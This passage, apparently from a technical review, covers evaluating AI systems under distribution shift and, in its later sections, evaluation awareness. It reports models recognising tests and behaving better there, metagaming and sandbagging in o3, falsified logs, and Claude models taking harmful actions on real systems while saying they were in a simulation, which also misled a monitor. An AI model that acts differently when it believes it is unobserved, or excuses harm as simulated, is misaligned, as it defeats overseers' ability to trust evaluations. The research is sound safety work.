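Here σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, ν is the square root of the average squared weight, and s is the assumed strength of the missing variables. For example, if σ is 0.4, ν is 1.41 and s is 0.1, the margin is about 0.06, so an estimated accuracy of 80% becomes a lower limit of about 74%. The evaluator can't measure s without deployment labels. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known features and measuring how much explanatory power is lost, but the unknown variables could be stronger than the ones removed. In the mathematics test, the worst case matched the true score at some value of s. This is weak support, because a margin that keeps growing will eventually cover any optimistic error, and the researchers used the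 true score to find the match.

In conversations, the deployment distribution also depends on the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* notes that what users write next can depend on the model's replies and on the interface. Weights based on conversations with an old model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

### Cheap signals and scarce labels

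Even with correct weights, evaluators may have too few expert labels for a precise score. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, developed an estimator called LACE for this problem. Experts grade a random subset of the test questions. For every question, the evaluator also collects cheap signals, such as another model's rating of the answer or the model's own stated confidence. The deployment version of the score is

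score = G − β × (S₁ − S₂)

G is the weighted average of the expert grades. S₁ is the weighted average of a signal that is easy to collect, taken over the graded questions, and S₂ is the same average over all the questions. The averages use importance weights based on a known attribute, such as subject or difficulty. β reflects how closely the signal tracks the expert grades.

Suppose experts grade 100 of 500 questions and G is 0.70. An AI judge's weighted average is 0.80 on the graded questions but 0.76 on all 500, which suggests that the graded questions happened to be easier for the model than the full set. With β = 0.5, the score becomes 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.68. The judge doesn't need to be accurate. If it rated every answer 0.1 too high, both averages would rise by 0.1 and the score would stay the same.

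In large samples, the cheap signals multiply the variance of the score by

1 − (1 − share of questions graded) × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in the weighted grades that the signals explain. If experts grade 20% of the questions and R² is 0.5, the variance falls by 40%, so 100 grades are worth about 167. The theorem assumes covariate shift and requires weights that are known and bounded. Cheap signals reduce sampling error, but they can't correct wrong weights.

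Zhang and colleagues did not test the deployment version. Their experiments estimated how accuracy varies within a benchmark, for example by difficulty. On eight benchmarks with three models, LACE's average squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of expert grades alone. This error was measured against the full set of 500 questions in each benchmark. For the wider population of questions, according to their theory, the gain is at most the total number of questions divided by the number graded, which is 2.5 when experts grade 200 of 500.

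LACE also needs the graded questions to be a random subset. If some human raters drop out, the remaining ratings may be unrepresentative. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of English proficiency, which could affect both whether raters drop out and what ratings they give. It proposes a method that corrects for dropout and covariate shift together.

### When part of deployment is new

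Importance weighting fails for scenarios that could not have appeared in the test. But if rewards have known limits, the evaluator can still calculate a range for the deployment score. Suppose 5% of deployment scenarios are of an unseen type and the other 95% keep the 60/40 mix. Agent A earns 0.95 × 0.690 = 0.656 from the familiar scenarios. The unseen ones add between 0, if it always fails, and 0.05, if it always succeeds.

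| | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.656 | 0.706 |
| Agent B | 0.806 | 0.856 |

These are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. More test runs would not narrow them, because their width is the unseen share times the range of rewards. They can still show which system is better. B's lowest possible score is above A's highest, so B is better however the agents handle the new scenarios. This holds as long as the unseen share is below about 13.6%.

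The same problem arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how another policy would do. If the old policy never took some action in some situations, the records don't show what that action would have led to. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) narrow the range of possible values for the new policy's performance by assuming smoothness, meaning the expected outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations.

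For example, suppose agent B scored 0.80 on the largest tested mazes, which were size 20, and the unseen scenarios are mazes of size 25. If its expected score changes by at most 0.02 per unit of size, it must score between 0.70 and 0.90 on the new mazes. Its overall score is then between 0.841 and 0.851, a range one fifth as wide as before.

If scores at two tested sizes differ by more than L allows, L is too small. Test data can't establish that L is large enough for untested sizes, where the agent might run out of memory and fail completely. Khan and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge to choose the measure of distance and varying L to see how the conclusion changes.

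### Limiting the size of the shift

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know the deployment mix but can say roughly how different it might be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of scenarios. For a 90/10 mix and a 60/40 mix, it is 0.3. If expected return in each scenario stays the same, then

|V(π; E) − V(π; D)| ≤ total variation distance × (highest return − lowest return)

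where the highest and lowest are taken over single scenarios. To see why, imagine turning the first mix into the second by moving probability from some scenarios to others. The distance is the total amount moved, and moving it can change the average by at most the difference between the best scenario and the worst.

The limit is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 for agent A and 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 for agent B, and each agent's score falls by exactly that amount. An evaluator who knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would get a limit of 0.3 for both agents, which is too loose to choose between them.

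Redko and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the total variation distance from a finite sample when the distributions could be anything. In the earlier example with odd and even numbers, the distance was 1, the maximum, yet simple threshold rules could hardly tell the two distributions apart. In practice, the evaluator has to use knowledge of the setting to argue for a limit on the shift. Redko and colleagues define the distance as twice the value used here, so formulas from different papers can differ by a factor of two.

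Distributionally robust evaluation reports the worst score over every distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. If deployment has only the two types of scenario and r is the largest total variation distance allowed, agent A's worst score is 0.885 − 0.65r and agent B's is 0.872 − 0.08r, for r up to 0.9. B's worst score is higher once r exceeds about 0.023. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes another version, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. This divergence is the average of ln w over deployment scenarios, and is about 0.31 for the two mixes.

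*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) provides a limit that is easier to interpret. Its method finds the fraction of the test population on which a model does worst. For agent A, the worst quarter consists of all the conflict scenarios, which are 10% of the test, and routine scenarios that make up another 15%. The average score in that quarter is (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.95) / 0.25 = 0.690. This is the lowest score possible if no type of scenario becomes more than four times as common as it was in the test, and the 60/40 mix reaches it.

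The method must choose the worst quarter by expected results, because choosing by the actual results of single runs would mostly select runs that went badly by chance. Subbaswamy and colleagues predict the expected loss from other parts of the data, then correct for errors in those predictions.

A search for the worst case can also find shifts that would never happen. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which, under the worst shift, doctors always test healthy patients and never sick ones. One solution is to restrict what can vary. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated a diagnostic model under changes in how often doctors order a test, while keeping the patient population fixed. When they let the whole population shift instead, the worst case had a very different age distribution, which they didn't want to study. But their method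 can only change how common the observed events are. As they note, data from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that emergency departments never see.

### Small changes in dynamics

The simulation lemma limits how much small changes in dynamics can add up to over a run. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, so the total discounted return is at most 1 / (1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The reward function stays the same, but for any state and action, the probabilities of the next state can change by a total variation distance of up to ε. Then the return of any fixed policy changes by at most

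γε / (1 − γ)²

At each step, the change has at most an ε chance of sending the agent to a different state, where it can lose at most the reward it would have earned from then on. Adding up the largest possible expected loss at each step gives the formula.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this counts some losses more than once. After the two runs have diverged, they can't diverge for the first time again. The chance that they still match after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which gives a smaller limit:

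1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

| Change per step, ε | Classic limit, out of 100 | Tight limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

With a change of 0.01 per step, the classic limit is almost uninformative. Under the tight limit, the agent can still lose half its return, as it does in an example from Lobel and Parr. In training, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In deployment, each step has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward, so its expected return falls from 100 to about 50.

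These limits apply to one policy in two environments. If developers deploy the policy that performs best in a simulator, its regret can be up to twice the limit, or about 18 out of 100 when ε is 0.001.

The classic limits assume that the largest change in dynamics occurs in every state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from an exact formula, in which the difference in return is the discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's path in the true environment. Changes in states that the policy never reaches don't affect this difference. If the dynamics differ by 0.01 only in states where the agent spends 1% of its discounted time, the limit falls from 99 to about 1. Developers need to know where the agent goes in deployment to use this smaller limit.

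Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are. If a slightly different tyre always leaves a car one millimetre from where the simulator predicts, ε is 1 and the lemma is useless, even though the car may drive almost identically. The lemma therefore works best for systems with few distinct states, where developers can estimate the transition probabilities from usage records.

### Mechanisms that stay the same

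The process that generates the data may stay the same even when frequencies change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of diseases causing symptoms. Under label shift, disease rates change but the symptoms of each disease stay the same, so an evaluator can estimate the new rates without diagnosing the new patients.

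In the earlier cough example, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones coughed in the test, and 36% of patients cough at the new clinic. If p is the share who are ill there,

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.36

so p is 0.1. Half the test patients were ill, so ill patients get a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones get 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which gives the 72% accuracy stated earlier. Lipton and colleagues do the same with any classifier's answers in place of coughs, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. With more than two labels, there are several equations to solve at once, based on a confusion matrix that records how often each answer occurs with each true label.

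*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that the equations have a unique solution only if the matrix is invertible. With two labels, ill and healthy patients must therefore cough at different rates. The difference also needs to be large. An error of one point in the share of patients who cough changes the estimate of p by less than two points if the rates are 90% and 30%, but by 20 points if they are 60% and 55%.

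Some failures of the assumption are easy to detect. If only 20% of the clinic's patients coughed, no value of p would fit, because even healthy patients are assumed to cough 30% of the time. A second symptom provides another check, since it should give the same estimate of p. But if a new strain of the disease causes less coughing, the estimate can look plausible and still be too low.

Causal transportability generalizes the idea from labels to any mechanism. The evaluator draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the variables whose mechanisms might differ between test and deployment. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a causal effect as transportable if the available data determine its value in deployment in every model that fits the marked diagram. A complete procedure decides whether an effect is transportable and, if so, gives the formula.

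Consider an AI tutor that helps 90% of experts and 50% of novices. A trial has equal numbers of each, so the tutor helps 70% of its users. In the trial, users correctly report which group they belong to. In deployment, 65% say they are experts. There are two possible explanations:

- More of the users really are experts. The evaluator should reweight, which gives 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 50% = 76%.
- The sign-up form has new wording, and 30% of novices now call themselves experts. The users are the same as before, so the tutor still helps 70%.

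The mark in the diagram is on expertise in the first case and on the self-report in the second. The trial results and the new self-reports are the same in both cases, but reweighting on every recorded variable would give the wrong answer in the second. The evaluator therefore has to know why a variable changed as well as how much.

The effect measured in a randomized trial carries over to another population without correction if the two populations differ only in how people come to receive the treatment. *External Validity* (2015) calls this direct transportability. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, transportability provides stronger formal results than other accounts of benchmark validity, but for a narrower kind of claim. Data can contradict some diagrams but can't prove one correct, because the strongest assumptions in a diagram are about the arrows and marks it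 leaves out. If a mechanism has changed but isn't marked, the formula can be wrong.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about individual answers instead of an average score. The system returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To do this for a multiple-choice test, a developer takes these steps:

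- Run the model on 99 questions with known answers. For each one, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
- Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
- For a new question, return every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the model gives at least a 20% probability. The method assumes that the new question and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new question's number is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't need to be accurate, but a poor model will return large sets, which may be of little use.

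Under covariate shift, a developer can weight the old questions to match the new ones. The coverage guarantee then holds on average but is less reliable for any one set of old questions. *JAWS* (2022) found that coverage with weighting varied about as much as unweighted coverage does when the sample is only as large as the effective sample size.

Coverage can also fail when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026), Doula and Mühlhäuser varied quantization and temperature, two settings that companies often change when they deploy a model. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability among its options. They tested eight small language models at three levels of quantization and four temperatures,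 aiming for 90% coverage.

The table shows average coverage with the models deployed at the lowest temperature (0.5) and the strongest quantization (4-bit). "Different settings" averages over thresholds from the other 11 combinations, and "worst settings" uses whichever of those gave each model the lowest coverage.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Different settings | Worst settings |
|---|---|---|---|
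| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 90% and 10%. A threshold that includes every answer above 20% would then drop the second answer, even if it is correct. The model's accuracy on the question stays the same because the first answer is still the most probable.

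On a fourth benchmark, coverage stayed within a few points of the target on average, and in some other cases it exceeded the target. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with different settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts how badly coverage fails. Coverage was most sensitive at low deployment temperatures, but the averages don't fully separate the two causes, because the thresholds came from settings that could differ in both.

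If developers know the deployment settings, they can recalculate the threshold for those settings. Otherwise, they can calculate a threshold for every combination of settings they might use and keep the highest. Using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but it produced larger sets of answers, and it protects only against the combinations the developers included.

### The assumptions side by side

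| Assumption | What the evaluator must know | What follows | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | How common each scenario is in both settings | One score, by importance weighting | Look for unfamiliar scenarios, calculate the effective sample size, label a few deployment cases | Outcomes change, or the weights miss a relevant feature |
| Partial overlap | The unseen share and the limits on reward | A range as wide as the unseen share times the range of rewards | Count the unfamiliar scenarios in deployment | More of deployment is new than expected |
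| Bounded shift | The largest plausible distance from the test | The worst score within that distance | Compare with past shifts | The shift is larger, or outcomes also change |
| Bounded change in dynamics | The largest change in next-state probabilities, and the discount factor | A limit on the change in return | Estimate transitions from deployment records | Small changes add up over long runs |
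| Label shift | How often each label leads to each answer, and the new frequency of answers | New label frequencies and one score | See whether a second predictor gives the same frequencies | The same label starts to produce different inputs |
| Stable causal mechanisms | A causal diagram showing what may differ | A formula, or a proof that none exists | Test the independences that the diagram implies | A mechanism without a mark changes |
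| Exchangeability | Correct answers for a sample from the same process and settings | Sets that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate | Measure coverage on labelled deployment cases | The inputs, the model or its settings change |

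## What happens when a model can tell a test from real use?

Reweighting can correct a score if the test includes every kind of scenario that occurs in deployment. A test can fail this condition even when its tasks are copies of real ones. If a language model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its score depends partly on whether the scenarios look like a test, and evaluators may have almost none that look like real use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness, whether or not it changes what the model does.

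Most of the shifts described so far come from outside the system, such as a new scanner or an older group of patients, but this one also depends on the model. The same test can be representative for a model that ignores the signs of a test but misleading for one that responds to them. If a new version of a model is better at spotting tests, an old test can become less informative even though neither the test nor the deployment setting has changed.

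### A score as a mixture

Suppose a model treats a share p of evaluation runs and a share q of deployment runs as tests. Let T be its average score in runs that it treats as tests and U its average score in all other runs. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

V(E) = pT + (1 − p)U

V(D) = qT + (1 − q)U

V(E) − V(D) = (p − q)(T − U)

For example, a model might handle 98% of harmful requests correctly when it classifies a run as a test and 80% otherwise. If it classifies 99% of evaluation runs and 5% of deployment runs as tests, it handles 97.8% of harmful requests correctly in the evaluation and 80.9% in deployment.

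More tests of the same kind would not close this 16.9-point gap. A thousand runs would include about ten that the model takes for real use, and a million would include about 10,000, but the average would stay at 97.8%. Evaluators usually don't know which runs those are, because the recognition happens inside the model. If they did, they could give those runs more weight, but the effective sample size of the thousand runs would be only about 11. If the model recognized every test, the results would contain no information about U, and the deployment score could be anywhere from 4.9% to 99.9%.

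*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on testing models whose behaviour depends on a hidden trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Evaluators who see only inputs and outputs can't reliably estimate the risk in deployment if they expect only a few of their tests to contain the trigger. With 1,000 tests and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the trigger in each, there is a 37% chance that it never appears and the results look the same as those of a model with no trigger. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how many real models behave this way.

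### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

The formula gives no bias if T equals U, however easily the model recognizes tests. Researchers measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it states in its written reasoning that it is in a test, and whether it changes its behaviour because it recognizes the test. These measurements should therefore be kept separate, since only the change in behaviour biases a score.

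OpenAI has measured the first two for GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave complete runs to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary ChatGPT use. Other monitors read the model's reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model, beyond what the scenario describes.

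| Source of runs | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
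| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Scheming tests check whether a model deceives people or secretly works against them, and reward hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. Only about one in 10,000 scheming runs passed for real use. Private tests were about as easy to identify as public ones, so the model didn't need to have seen a test before to recognize it.

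The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. In deployment simulation, where GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real conversations, the detector classified 5.12% of the runs as tests, close to the rate for real use.

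Detection was nearly universal across the tests, but the other two measures varied widely. The scheming figures pool 15 tests, but most of the stated awareness came from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.68%. In eight of the 15 tests, the monitor found no stated awareness, although the detector classified more than 99% of the runs as tests. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show which scores are biased.

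The detection figures also don't give p and q directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about an interaction doesn't reveal whether it recognized the test while answering the original prompt. GPT-5.2's detector read the whole run only to classify it. If the model recognized tests as often as the detector did while it worked, p − q would be about 0.94, and a 2-point difference between T and U would bias the score by 1.9 points. If the model seldom considered whether it was being tested, the bias would be smaller.

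### Why silence is weak evidence

Statements in a model's output that it is being tested are easy to monitor, and developers and evaluators act on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because such statements appeared too often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often they appear in the Beam model's output in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a lack of statements is not evidence that a model is unaware.

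Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness inside six openly available models. They trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score how much each prompt resembles a test. Given a random benchmark prompt and a random prompt from a real conversation, the best probe for each model scored the benchmark prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to write that it was in a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction in the model's activity.

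These results have two weaknesses. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no stated awareness, which limits how high the correlation could be. The benchmark prompts also differed from the real conversations in subject and style, so the probe may partly have detected those differences.

A model can behave differently in tests without saying that it is being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no statement about being in a test. The gap in the use of type hints was still 7.0% in the larger model and 65.3% in the smaller one. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the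 behaviour can persist without such statements, but not that it is common.

Models sometimes recognize a test from signs that its designers did not expect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios in which AI agents have an opportunity to misbehave, and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Adding realistic detail to an implausible task might therefore do little to reduce awareness. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models.

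### How training encourages reasoning about tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, traced metagaming through the training of OpenAI's o3 model (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*). They examined a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it wasn't training on alignment tasks. In tests of ability, the share in which it said this stayed at zero, but metagaming rose in both kinds of test.

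Metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, awareness rose sharply over training when the instructions said that scoring above a threshold would prevent the model's release, but not when they said that scoring below it would.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that reasoning about graders helps models earn reward in many tasks, so reinforcement learning may favour it. Evidence from other models partly supports this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. Stated awareness of being tested was similar after the first two stages, in which the model learned from example answers and then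 from preferences, and much higher after reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues also found an increase after the last stage in the larger of two OLMo models, from 3.8% to 6.1% of answers. In the smaller model, the final rate was no higher than after the first stage.

Alignment training did not reliably remove the reasoning from o3. The table compares the model at the end of the ability-focused stage with the version OpenAI released. In the tests, the model could falsify a log, deliberately underperform, or falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give no matching figures for misaligned actions in the coding test.

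| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The apparent success on log falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to reason about oversight without writing that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the second case, the good behaviour might disappear wherever the model thought nobody was watching.

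### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that metagames more can still behave badly in tests. During o3's ability-focused training, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high in many of the alignment tests, even though metagaming was also common in them. A model can recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards, for example by assuming that following every instruction, even a dangerous one, will score well.

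Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the tests for scheming, 72.7 in the tests for reward hacking, and 0.08 in real use. The monitors based their ratings on the model's reasoning and actions, so the ratings don't show what the model would have done without the metagaming.

Researchers can study whether recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the model's internal activity, a technique known as steering. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that Sonnet had behaved well partly because it recognized the tests, although the suppressed features might also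 have supported good behaviour directly.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found neurons whose activity changed in sentences where the model said it was in a test, then held those neurons at the level they usually had in other sentences. Doing this to 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated such statements. In general, the more neurons they held fixed, the more often the model complied with harmful requests.

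The missing statements could not explain most of the change. On questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The researchers then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. By comparing the results, they divided the drop in refusals into three parts:

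| Cause of the drop in refusals | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| Loss of the statements about a test | 4–10% |
| Direct effect on refusal | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit and may be zero, given its margin of error. The last share is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, because it also includes the effects of any other changes the intervention caused. So at most about half of the drop was due to the model no longer recognizing the test.

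The estimated bias depends heavily on whether the intervention also affects refusal directly. Suppose an intervention removes recognition in 40% of runs and lowers the refusal rate by 8 points. If the whole drop comes from removing recognition, the difference between T and U is 8 / 0.40 = 20 points. With p − q at 0.94, the test would then overstate the refusal rate by about 19 points. If half of the drop was a direct effect on refusal, the test would overstate the rate by only about 9 points.

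The estimate covers one model and one kind of behaviour. The direct effect could be larger than measured, because the researchers preserved only one internal direction for refusal per layer and others may exist. In a separate test with harmful tasks for agents, holding 1,000 neurons fixed made the model say much less often that it was being tested, but barely changed how often it refused.

The effect also depends on which kind of test the model's reasoning describes. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, the researchers inserted opening sentences describing one kind of test or the other into runs that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 openings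 shifted compliance in the expected direction.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests in real use, 60% when it classifies them as ability tests and 20% when it classifies them as safety tests. An evaluation in which it classifies half the requests each way would give the correct figure of 40%, but only by luck. A small change in wording that made it classify every request as a safety test would halve the measured rate without making the model any safer in use.

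### When a model mistakes real use for a test

Models can behave worse when they recognize a test, as well as better, which is the more common worry. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, similarly warn that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences. The test score then understates how well such a model behaves in ordinary use, but the same behaviour becomes dangerous if the model mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

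In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had at first concluded that the models did so because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, it decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

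The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote during one incident that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points within the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued to act in much the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown pieces of the original evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the systems real. The model's stated belief may therefore have been partly an excuse to continue the task.

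The other models' behavior is also a reason for caution about stated beliefs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of the reruns. A single run in which a model concludes that its surroundings are real and stops is therefore weak evidence that it would do so again.

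Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every such run, the model expressed the belief that the situation was fake in some way, which this time was true. The results therefore don't show how the newer models would act if they believed the systems were real, or how often they would mistake real systems for simulated ones.

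Training may make models more likely to mistake real use for a test. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to treat ambiguous situations as simulations too. Even rare mistakes of this kind could do harm in a widely used model, so an evaluator should not dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model correctly identified it as a test.

The same mistake can spread to the systems that check a model's behaviour. When Anthropic gave one of its monitors the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those tests included no cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could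 not be solved within the permitted scope.

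## How accurately have tests before release forecast behaviour in deployment?

Before releasing several versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote down forecasts of how they would behave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. It made the forecasts with a method called deployment simulation, which uses real conversations in place of artificial test prompts. Many forecasts were close, but a few were badly wrong, and other methods are needed for very rare failures.

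### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

- Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
- Have the new model write the next reply.
- Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any new ones to the list of behaviours to track.
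- Have an automated grader check each reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
- After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Because the scenarios come from real use, the evaluator doesn't need importance weights, and the model has few signs that it is in a test.

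The forecast is valid only if users bring similar conversations to the new model and the simulation runs the model with the same instructions and tools as the product. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can miss problems that develop as a user and the new model react to each other. However, preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Comparing the forecast rate with the rate measured after release works only if the grader makes the same errors in both, and the comparison can't reveal those shared errors. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, a forecast of 50 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 50, even though the true rate is 100. Graders for deceptive behaviour often rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

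### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding products and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

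The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content, inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished work. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

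The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Lying about tools" means misstating or inventing a tool's results, and "confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
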